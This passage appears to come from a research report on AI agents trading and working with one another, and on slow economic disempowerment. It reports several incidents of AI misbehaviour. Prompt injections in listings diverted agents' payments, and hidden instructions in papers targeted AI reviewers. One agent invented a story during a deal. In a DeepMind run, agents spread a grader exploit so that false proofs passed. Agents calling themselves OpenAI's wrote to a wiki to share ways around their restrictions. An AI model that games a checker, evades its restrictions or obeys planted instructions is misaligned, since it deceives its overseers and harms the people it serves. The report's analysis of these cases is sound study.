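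Some businesses also put fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, while hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Another small model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes kept buying without applying any criteria. A count of completed orders would have made its market look busy, even if the customers were losing money. Newer models have replaced all of these models and may have different weaknesses.

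### A staff marketplace with real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on Slack for 69 of the company's employees during one week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals from over 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

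Three other versions of the market ran at the same time, but their deals were hypothetical. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent. These gaps are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling.

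People hardly noticed a difference between the models. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on average. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Relying on people to complain may therefore be a poor safeguard against a weak agent.

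The agents also had little information to work from. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had. Another made up a story about moving into a new home while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog. People discovered the duplicate purchase when they met to collect their goods, a check that many digital purchases lack.

Anthropic judged that the market worked well, and 46% of the participants it asked said they would pay for such a service. But the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, with small budgets and little reason to cheat. They also had only a week and no reason to buy things for resale. The trial therefore shows that agents can complete ordinary trades, but little about feedback between prices.

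### Payments between programs on public blockchains

Far larger numbers come from blockchains, which are public ledgers that anyone can search. The most widely used system for agent payments is x402, which Coinbase created. A program requests something from a server, such as data, and the server replies with a price. The program signs a payment in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator then records the payment on the blockchain and usually covers the network fee.

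x402 carried about 3.5 million transactions a day at its peak in late 2025, according to *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026). But the ledger does not record whether an AI made a payment, whether the buyer and seller are the same person, or whether the seller delivered anything. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 280 days of payments, up to June 2026, on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase, to find out how many could reflect independent demand.

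Ling and colleagues checked whether money ever reached anyone outside the payer's group. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or had matching address endings, and then sorted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. Analysts of other markets look for identical amounts, machine-like timing and many accounts with one source of money, but these signs are of little use here because real AI agents are automated, often pay a fixed price per request, and may all get their money from one company's account.

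- Fictitious payments were 21.2% of the number and 54.1% of the value. A wallet paid itself, or the money circulated in a group that never paid anyone outside it.
- Internal payments were 63.8% of the number and 16.8% of the value. Payer and recipient belonged to the same group, but some money left it.
- Unattributed payments were 15.0% of the number and 29.1% of the value. They went to someone outside any group the researchers could link to the payer.

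Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and all stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal group made 31.6 million payments from 337 wallets to a hub advertised by a service called lnpay. The hub received $415,765 and sent 98.3% of it back to the wallet that had funded the group. The group made almost a quarter of all x402 payments on Base at a net cost of $6,917.

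Such payments are cheap because facilitators cover the network fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. They can also raise a service's place in public rankings, which list services by number of payments. The largest sustained fall in activity began on 1 January 2026, the day the main facilitator introduced a fee. Some large groups were also winding down that month, so the fee may not explain the whole fall.

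The total depends enormously on what analysts count. This table covers the same blockchain and the same 280 days.

| What counts | Value |
|---|---|
| Every USDC transfer sent by an address that ever relayed a signed payment | $42.3 billion |
| Every signed USDC payment | $772.1 million |
| Signed payments through a known x402 facilitator | $44.1 million |
| The same, without fictitious payments | $20.3 million |
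| Unattributed payments only | $12.8 million |
| Unattributed payments to a service in Coinbase's x402 catalogue | $187,861 |

Independent demand is between the last figure and $20.3 million. The lower figure leaves out every service that isn't in the catalogue, and the upper one counts all the internal payments as if they were made for real customers. Some may have been, because a company that holds wallets for many customers would produce the same pattern.

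Other analysts also discard about half of the value or more. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, started with $52.7 million on three blockchains and was left with $25.6 million after removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. According to Four Pillars, the analytics firm Artemis classed an average of 64% of transactions as "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026, with a one-day peak of 90%. Artemis keeps its detailed rules secret to prevent evasion, so outsiders can't check them. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by a16z crypto, an investor in the industry, gives three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million reported, $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after Artemis's filter.

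Even genuine purchases may not come from AI agents. Hodge estimates that between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million looks agentic, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025. The higher estimate includes every payer whose payments average under a dollar and vary in size. The lower estimate includes only those payers who were also active for months and either appear in a public registry of agents or bought from more than one seller. Both estimates would miss an AI agent that repeatedly buys one service at a fixed price, so the true share could be higher.

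A small real market seems to exist. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found that about 1,300 sellers on Base received at least ten payments in July. Roughly three quarters of them were still trading in August, compared with only 4.6% of sellers with fewer than ten payments. But 88% of the $2.6 billion went through a single contract for moving funds between blockchains, and two repeating loops made 83% of the payments Bitquery classed as coming from agents.

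### When volume rises but final purchases do not

High trading volume between agents can have three explanations. It may be intermediate trade, in which agents buy what they need to serve a customer. Agents may be trading partly to collect a subsidy. Or the trade may be circular, with money returning to where it started and no final buyer.

Suppose a customer pays a writing agent $1,000 a month for market reports, and nobody else outside the system buys anything. In January, the agent does all the work itself. In February, it pays a research agent $600, and the research agent pays a data agent $200. In March, the platform starts paying a 5% reward on jobs between agents, so the agents order another $5,000 of jobs from one another to collect $250. In April, one operator also sends the same $100 around a ring of its own wallets in 200 payments.

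| Month | What is new | Payments between agents | Total volume | Final purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Nothing | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| February | Intermediate trade | $800 | $1,800 | $1,000 |
| March | Subsidised jobs | $5,800 | $6,800 | $1,000 |
| April | Circular payments | $25,800 | $26,800 | $1,000 |

Excluding the rewards, volume has grown almost 27-fold, but the customer still spends $1,000. February's increase is harmless and may even mean better reports. Economists avoid counting the same work twice by adding up what each business earns after paying its suppliers. In February that is $400 for the writing agent, $400 for the research agent and $200 for the data agent, which adds up to the $1,000 the customer spent.

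On Virtuals Protocol, a platform where AI agents hire one another, transaction volume has far exceeded the agents' revenue. Its Agent Commerce Protocol holds each payment in escrow while an agent does the job, and the platform measures output by what it calls "agentic GDP". According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a company that sells blockchain services, "agentic GDP" had reached $479 million over 1.77 million jobs by March 2026, while the agents' total revenue was about $1.16 million. Revenue was therefore about 0.24% of "agentic GDP".

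Much of the gap comes from the definition. *OKX Ventures Maps AI Agent Economy as x402 Transactions Crater 92%* (Kim, 2026) summarises an investor's report which found that three agents produced 84.9% of the total. All three carry out transactions for users, and their figures include the money they handle as well as their fees. If an agent charges $10 to exchange $10,000 of tokens, this method adds $10,000 to the total, while GDP would count only the $10 service.

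Subsidies may also play a part. In February 2026, Virtuals began to pay up to $1 million a month to agents that sell services, with larger payments to those that complete more jobs, get better ratings and earn more. The monthly maximum is nearly as much as all the agents had earned in total by March. A subsidy like this can help a new market attract its first sellers, and it does not make the jobs fake. Copper's *Opening bell*, a newsletter from a digital-asset company, lists Virtuals among the services whose x402 payments show no self-payment. Judging the subsidy's effect would require knowing how much trade continues without it, and there are no figures for that yet.

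These blockchain records are weaker evidence of endogenous risk than their size suggests. When one operator controls both wallets, the transactions inflate activity figures without anyone reacting to another party. The "hot-potato" trades in the 2010 Flash Crash, by contrast, were between separate firms. A feedback loop would need others to respond to the inflated figures, for example by building services or buying tokens because x402 looks popular, which would give operators more reason to inflate them. The rankings make such a loop possible, but these studies don't measure whether it happened.

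### How much commerce runs between agents?

Nobody knows how much AI agents buy from one another. Public blockchains are the easiest place to look, but they record only the payments made on them. Purchases by card, bank transfer or prepaid subscription leave no public record of whether AI agents chose or sold the product. A newer system from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo settled only about $25,000 in its first weeks in 2026, according to Visa, which helped build it.

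A company's own records could also be misleading. If a buying agent pays a selling agent for data that no one uses, both companies will record an ordinary purchase. To find out whether the purchase served anyone, an investigator would have to trace the data to a person or business that wanted the result, and payment records don't go nearly that far.

The field evidence also doesn't include a market where independent AI agents set prices for one another over months. The Amazon case had the feedback but no AI, and Anthropic's staff market had AI agents but lasted only a week. The blockchains carry many automated payments, but many of these are for tiny fixed amounts, so there is little negotiation that could drive prices out of control.

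## Field evidence: workflows in which AI systems answer each other

A payment on a blockchain does not show whether anyone delivered the service. Many office records have a similar weakness, because their readers never saw the work described. In medical billing, hiring and scientific peer review, AI systems now write many of these records, and other AI systems help judge them.

| Workflow | What AI writes | What AI helps to decide | Ground truth |
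|---|---|---|---|
| Medical billing | Visit notes and billing codes | Whether an insurer pays the full claim | How sick the patient was and what care they received |
| Hiring | Résumés and cover letters | Who reaches the shortlist | How well the applicant can do the job |
| Peer review | Parts of papers | What the reviews say | Whether the paper's findings are correct |

Most of these systems are not full AI agents, because a doctor still signs the note and a person still submits the application.

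### Medical billing

An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the visit note. Coding software then suggests the billing codes that determine what the insurer pays. Insurers pay more for complex visits, and they can pay more for a hospital stay if the record lists additional diagnoses. The share of surveyed clinicians who use AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

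The best-designed study covers a single health system. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians at the University of California San Francisco who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, across 1.2 million outpatient visits from January 2023 to April 2025. It measured billing in relative value units, the points that set the price of medical work in the US. Adopters had 0.80 more visits a week and billed 0.04 more units per visit. Their weekly billing was 1.81 units higher, worth about $3,044 a year for each physician. For a physician with ten visits a week, the higher billing per visit would explain only about 0.4 of those 1.81 units, so most of the increase would come from seeing more patients.

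Insurers did not deny adopters' claims more often. But the physicians chose whether to use a scribe, so adopters may have differed in other ways. The study also cannot distinguish upcoding (billing for a more complex visit than took place) from more care or more accurate coding.

Other reports show larger increases but have weaker designs. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system earned $1,004 more per provider each month, about four times the San Francisco figure. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* followed six health systems from 2018 to 2024. The share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points. But the analysis has no comparison group, and the US rules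 for coding these visits changed in 2021, before most of the systems' AI use.

Only a comparison with the care itself can show whether the record has drifted. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a group of US health insurers, has tried to make this comparison. Its *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* found that hospital costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024 among 62 million members. It attributed about a fifth of that rise, or 1.8 percentage points, to more intensive coding without any increase in care.

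Two other publications, both from BCBSA, connect such coding to AI. In *AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, the hospitals with the fastest rise in diagnoses of anemia after childbirth had no matching rise in treatment. *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* describes a hospital whose complexity rating rose by 6.7% after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in the state. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that by September 2026 BCBSA put the cost at about $942 million over two years.

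These comparisons measure the right thing but are inconclusive. A woman can have mild anemia without needing a transfusion. The association also identified some hospitals as likely AI users because their billing resembled that of known users, so it is hard to use that billing as evidence of AI's effects. And insurers have a financial interest in the answer.

In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association argues that patients are older and sicker and that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals. It cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick a hospital's patients are. But that index is based on hospitals' billing categories, so it would also rise if only the coding had changed. Vendors say their tools correct years of incomplete notes. If so, a rise in coding could make the records more accurate.

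**How insurers respond.** Some insurers now downcode claims, automatically paying for a lower level of care than the one billed. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) report in *Policy brief* that in October 2025 Cigna began to reduce many claims for complex visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them. The hospital association says that insurers with such programs often cut payments without reviewing the medical record, and often reverse the cuts on appeal.

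A downcoding program can get total spending right while making individual records worse. Suppose that 50 of a clinic's 100 visits are complex but its software bills 60 as complex, so ten bills are wrong. The insurer cuts ten of the 60 without reading the notes. It now pays for exactly 50 complex visits, but on average about eight of the ten cuts fall on visits that were complex, and about eight simple visits keep the higher payment. Wrong payments rise from ten to about 17. The clinic also has a new reason to bill more visits as complex next year.

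Dai and colleagues call this a coding arms race. They forecast that insurers' responses will erode the early gains, leaving clinics that adopt scribes late with lower base rates and none of the earlier income. The San Francisco data end six months before Cigna's policy began, so they cover the billing side of the loop but little of the insurers' response.

The billing figures also don't test the theory that similar AI models make similar mistakes. Ross and colleagues call the theory's relevance outside finance an open question. Its application to billing remains hypothetical until someone checks the output of different vendors' tools against what happened in the examination room to see whether they make the same errors. GAO notes that some scribes may not keep recordings or transcripts, so this check may be difficult.

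### Hiring

Employers used to learn something about an applicant from a tailored cover letter, partly because it took effort to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured what happened when that effort disappeared on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they engaged with the job description.

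Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 cut in price. Among hired workers, those with scores one standard deviation higher were also about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

By the spring of 2024, the higher score was worth only about $15, and it no longer predicted a five-star result. The later estimate is based on just 1,659 hires, but it is precise enough to rule out a link even a third as strong as the old one. The time workers spent on an application still predicted success almost as well as before, but employers cannot see that time and could no longer infer it from the proposals. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, higher scores went with less time spent. Their average score was 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before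 ChatGPT.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied that tool's April 2023 launch more closely, using more than five million cover letters from eight months of that year. The correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. Letters written without the tool also lost value, because employers could not tell which ones AI had written. Experienced employers reacted most. Employers also gave more weight to workers' past jobs and ratings, and the correlation between these reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22%.

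Employers therefore noticed the problem quickly and turned to evidence that was harder to fake. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or completed jobs in the first few months, the only period they studied. But when Galdin and Silbert used an economic model to simulate written proposals losing all their value, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. In practice, the proposals kept some influence on hiring.

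The two results are compatible if employers fill as many jobs as before but choose less well among applicants. Reputation may be a poor replacement for the letter. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else employers could see about workers, including their reputation, explained only about 3% of differences in ability. Newcomers have no reputation, and 71% of applicants in the earlier period had never won a job on the platform.

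The employers in both studies were people. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used AI both to write résumés and to judge them. They asked several language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to produce new versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, and then had the models judge the résumés. Most of the models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for content quality.

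In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Models were less consistent in favoring their own writing over other models'. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own over that of two competitors, but GPT-4o showed no steady preference for its own, so some of the applicants' advantage may come from AI-polished prose in general rather than from using the employer's model.

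Telling a model to ignore who wrote the résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias against human writing by 17–63%. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the experiment. The simulation also stops at the shortlist, so it cannot show whether the chosen applicants would do the job worse. The results do suggest a loop in which applicants who learn which model an employer uses have a reason to use it too, which would make their résumés more alike and less useful for telling them apart.

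### Peer review

Of the three workflows, peer review has the outcomes that take longest to verify, because it can take years to learn whether a scientific paper is right. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) reports a large randomized experiment at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, in which some reviewers received AI-written suggestions about vague or mistaken comments in their reviews. The trial covered more than 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised what they had written. This is good evidence that AI changes reviews, but it does not show that the conference accepted more papers with correct findings.

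The reviewers in that trial were people who could ignore the advice. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, had judged 21% of about 75,800 reviews for the next year's conference to be entirely AI-written. Pangram judged only 1% of the papers to be entirely AI-written. If those papers received AI reviews at the same rate as the others, AI would have written both the paper and the review in about 0.2% of cases. Detectors make mistakes, and many more papers contain some AI text, but the figures suggest that such pairings were still rare.

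Some authors had already begun to write for AI reviewers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found 17 draft papers containing hidden instructions, such as "give only positive reviews". Like Navinder Singh Sarao's false orders in the futures market, these instructions were meant to influence programs without people noticing. A reviewer who pastes such a paper into a chatbot may pass on the author's opinion of it as an independent judgment.

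### When agents talk mainly to each other

In simpler settings, where agents exchange messages with little human input, conversations can drift far from where they began. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes conversations between two copies of the model with no set task. Most moved from philosophy to expressions of gratitude and then to spiritual themes, and some ended in emojis or silence. The same thing happened within 50 turns in about 13% of test conversations where the model had a task or role. This shows that two copies can reinforce a tendency that a person would probably interrupt, though the drift is not an error in itself, since an open-ended chat has no ground truth.

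Drift is easier to recognize in a shop, because a shop has costs and prices. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a small office shop run by one Claude agent, with another acting as chief executive. The executive was supposed to impose discipline, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Staff sometimes found that the two had talked through the night about "eternal transcendence". Making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before it replied to customers helped more than adding a manager built on the same model. These are a company's observations of one small shop, but the difference is informative because checking supplier prices brings in information from outside the agents' conversation, which a second agent's approval does not.

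Anthropic also says that agents cooperate well when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble treating each other as lasting peers with goals of their own. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reviews one of the much larger collections of agent conversations that now exist, taken from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Posts on a social network are hard to score for accuracy, so a task with right and wrong answers is more useful for studying decoupling.

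In 2026, Google DeepMind set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematics problems. This account follows Clark in *Import AI 472*. The agents could post on a message board, write to each other privately and read every accepted solution in a shared library. They were instructed not to cheat. An automatic grader was meant to determine whether each proof was valid.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a way to make the grader accept a false proof. The method spread through the shared library and private messages, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to pass all 34 remaining problems. The record showed a perfect score, although only 37 of the 71 problems had genuine solutions.

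DeepMind sorted the agents by how they behaved:

- 9% exploited the flaw.
- 5% hesitated and then joined in.
- 24% refused and objected, for instance by warning others, reporting the flaw or proposing repairs.
- 62% never noticed, because the cheating moved so fast.

The agents that joined in were reacting to the others. A problem left the pool once the grader accepted a solution, so an agent working on an honest proof could lose its chance to a cheat. Some also saw false proofs pass and concluded that the threatened penalty was a bluff. The agents that objected were right and outnumbered the cheats, but nobody was monitoring the reporting channel and the agents could not remove a false proof from the library.

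This was a single run, so the percentages may not carry over to other groups of agents. But agents have also shared shortcuts outside planned experiments. Clark reports that researchers found about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were only supposed to read the internet during a task, but they found a way to write to the wiki, where they pooled answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

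### How outside checks limit the error

A simple recursion describes how errors build up in a chain of this kind. Let eₙ be the error in a record after n rounds. Then

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)(a × eₙ + b).

- a is the fraction of the existing error that each round passes on.
- b is the bias that each round adds.
- c is the fraction of the resulting error that outside checks remove.

If a(1 − c) is below 1, the error settles at

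lasting error = (1 − c)b/[1 − a(1 − c)].

Suppose an AI scribe drafts each visit note partly from the previous note. It carries over 95% of the wrong diagnoses already on file, so a = 0.95, and adds one new wrong diagnosis per 100 patients each round, so b = 1. The records start without errors.

| Errors removed by outside checks each round (c) | Wrong diagnoses per 100 patients after 10 rounds | Lasting level |
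|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first few checks reduce errors the most. Removing 10% of the errors in each round cuts their long-run level by more than two thirds, because a corrected mistake does not reappear in every later note. Without checks, errors keep accumulating, and after ten rounds the record has reached only 40% of its eventual error.

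Here a(1 − c) is the equivalent of the loop gain k in a market, and error grows when it exceeds 1. When errors multiply, a can exceed 1, as it did for a time when DeepMind's agents copied a successful cheat. At a = 1.1, outside checks would have to remove more than about 9% of the error in each round to stop it from growing. In the DeepMind experiment, 24 of the 100 agents objected, but nothing was removed from the library as a result of their reports, so c stayed at zero.

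A check counts towards c only if it compares a record with the ground truth. An insurer's software that compares a billing code with an AI-written note can catch a code that the note doesn't support, but not a symptom in the note that the patient never mentioned. A second AI reviewer of the same note may help little if both reviewers make similar mistakes, for the same reason that more trading agents cannot lower the floor on diversification. Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the recording of a visit with the signed note. Auditing and fully correcting one record in ten would make c 0.1 on average.

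The recursion treats a, b and c as constants, but in practice they can influence one another. A clinic that trusts its scribe may check fewer notes, which lowers c, and an insurer's automatic cuts may push the clinic to code more aggressively, which raises b. None of the studies of billing or hiring estimates a, b or c.

### Model collapse and the value of real data

The best-known example of such a chain involves training AI models rather than having them work together. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. Rare cases disappeared first, and the output of later generations became increasingly narrow and distorted, a process called model collapse.

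Repeated copying without going back to the original data can lose information even when nobody adds anything false. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, measures their average and spread, draws the next 100 from a new curve with those measurements, and keeps repeating the process. A sample tends to miss the extremes, so if each generation uses the spread of its sample unadjusted, the variance shrinks by 1% per generation on average. The expected variance is about 37% of the original after 100 generations and about 5% after 300.

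In Shumailov and colleagues' language-model experiment, keeping 10% of the original data in each generation's training left only minor damage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) gave a stronger reply to concerns about model collapse in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, where they argued that developers add AI-generated text to existing data rather than replacing it. In their linear model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when new data replace old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-generation level when the data accumulate. By the nth generation, the newest batch is only 1/n of the data, so its random error adds only 1/n² as much variance as the first batch did, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches about 1.64.

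This reply works well against random error but less well against a bias that always points the same way. Suppose that each generation learns the average of all the data so far and then produces a new batch that is b higher than that average. The average rises by b/2 in the second generation, b/3 in the third and so on. After 100 generations it is too high by about 4.2b, compared with 99b if each batch replaced the earlier data, but the error keeps growing. If instead real data make up 10% of every generation's training set, the error settles at 9b, which is what the recursion gives for a = 1 and c = 0.1.

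Old evidence may not be enough to keep office records accurate. Random errors in medical notes can cancel out, but a tool that vendors sell for its effect on revenue may bias them towards higher billing codes year after year. Keeping medical records accurate takes new observations of patients, because even an archive of accurate notes from 2020 would not show whether a patient has kidney disease in 2026.

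### Where the comparison with markets fails

Most workflows have no prices, leverage or sudden sales. A fall in one asset's price can force a fund to sell other assets, but a wrong diagnosis in one patient's file does not force a clinic to add a wrong diagnosis to another's. Errors can therefore accumulate for years without causing anything like a crash. The effects can still spread financially, for example when an insurer lowers its rates for every clinic because some code aggressively, but contracts and annual budgets usually slow this.

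Workflows also lack a trader who profits from correcting errors in either direction. An insurer gains by finding bills that are too high but has no reason to look for those that are too low, while a hospital has the opposite incentive. If both argued from evidence about the patient's visit, their disputes could make the record more accurate. When both rely on automatic rules, payments may depend more on who has the better software than on what happened during the visit.

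The DeepMind experiment shows that drift can be sudden even without leverage. The agents copied each other within minutes and competed for a limited pool of problems, so each had a reason to act before the others. Job applicants also compete for limited places, but employers on Freelancer.com could stop trusting cover letters and look at past work instead. An insurer can't do the same with medical claims, because it has to pay on the basis of the record even if it no longer believes it.

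## The argument that a whole economy could stop serving people

Billing, hiring and peer review still involve people who need a real result beyond the paperwork, such as a patient who wants to get well or an employer who wants the job done. Some researchers who study risks from advanced AI think such needs could lose their influence across a whole economy. Companies and governments would keep trading, investing and growing, but less and less of their activity would benefit people. Output, profits and asset prices could then stop reflecting the ground truth, which is how well the economy meets people's needs.

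### Companies that trade mainly with each other

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story about a "production web". It begins with software that helps managers run their companies. The companies that rely on it most grow fastest. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities then trade mostly with each other, because they negotiate faster than companies run by people. Once they have robots and factories that can build almost anything, they need nothing from outside the group. Software and robots replace nearly all of their workers, who leave with generous payoffs.

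Each company roughly tries to maximise production in its industry, and people enjoy plenty of cheap goods. That makes the companies hard to challenge under competition law, because courts look for harm to consumers. The companies also stop using banks and ordinary currencies, so auditors lose track of what they do. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. Eventually the companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and people die out.

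Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, nobody can stop the companies after about two years. The outcome stays the same because competition pushes in the same direction whoever takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one person wanders off. Fixing or closing a single company might therefore achieve little.

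The strength of that push is uncertain. One reviewer who admired Critch's post still found its assumption of efficiency unconvincing, because big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel.

The effect of competition also depends on how much companies spend on serving people. Suppose two AI-run companies earn the same return and grow in proportion to the profits they reinvest. One spends 1% of its profits on people, the other spends 5%, and both reinvest the rest. By the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,900-fold, so it is smaller but still a major company. If it had spent 50%, it would have grown only about 105-fold. Competition would therefore do little to eliminate companies that merely pay dividends or taxes, but it could eliminate those that wait for a person to approve every deal.

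### Why institutions might need people less

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to governments and culture. They don't assume that any AI system seeks power or that AI suddenly becomes much more capable. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at almost every job, including running companies, drafting laws and producing culture.
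2. Companies and states that hold back from using them lose business or power to those that don't.
3. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and officials.
4. As that dependence fades, ownership, elections and consumer choice are too weak to keep institutions serving people.
5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others, until people can no longer win it back.

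Oil states are the usual evidence that governments neglect people they don't need. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares a government funded by AI revenue to one funded by oil, such as Venezuela's, Saudi Arabia's or Oman's. It claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have high average incomes, though neither is a democracy. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. This suggests that established institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. But Norway still needs its workers, so it doesn't show what would happen if their labour lost most of its value.

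### How this differs from a crash

The decoupling that Kulveit and colleagues fear might take decades and would involve no forced sales. A liquidity spiral, by contrast, pushes prices down within days or minutes. Everyone can see the losses, and prices usually recover once buyers return. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) similarly distinguish sudden failures, such as a blackout in an AI-run power grid, from slow erosion, such as growing polarisation on social media.

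Slow decoupling could even look like success. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people consume 80 and companies invest 20. If consumption then grows by 1% a year and investment by 15%, total output grows faster each year while the share that people consume falls.

| | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 80 | 88 | 98 |
| Investment | 20 | 81 | 327 |
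| Total output | 100 | 169 | 425 |
| Consumption as a share of output | 80% | 52% | 23% |

Output has grown by about 7.5% a year, and people consume 22% more than they did at the start. Heavy investment amounts to decoupling if the new factories go on producing mainly more factories, but not if they later produce homes and medicines. The table can't show which is happening.

People's living standards may not reveal the problem either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but lose any meaningful say over where civilisation is going. It counts the loss as permanent only if no realistic way to restore their influence remains.

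A slow change across the economy could still be abrupt in a single industry. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models companies that can employ people, AI or both. In mixed companies, the human share can shrink gradually as AI improves. In an industry divided into all-human and all-machine companies, a small improvement in AI can eliminate all the human companies at once.

### Would a boundary around the agent economy help?

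Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with each other. They classify these economies as emergent (arising without a plan) or intentional, and as permeable or impermeable, depending on how much the sandbox economy and the human economy affect each other.

| | Permeable | Impermeable |
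|---|---|---|
| **Emergent** | Agents simply join the existing economy | Practical obstacles to trade between agents and people happen to keep them apart |
| **Intentional** | A planned market with controlled links to ordinary money | A closed market for testing agents |

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect a vast and highly permeable economy of AI agents to emerge unless something changes. Companies are already deploying agents, and common protocols let those agents work with each other and with outside tools. If one bank kept its agents out of ordinary markets, it would lose business to other banks, and trouble could still spread through those banks. Keeping the agent economy separate from ordinary markets would therefore require many companies and governments to act together.

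The main benefit of separation is protection from crashes. Suppose agents' markets hold assets worth $100 billion, and prices halve. If people and ordinary companies own 20% of the assets, they lose $10 billion. If a rule limits them to 2%, they lose $1 billion. One way to separate the two economies is to give agents their own currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed economy would be useless, because its agents couldn't do anything for anyone outside it.

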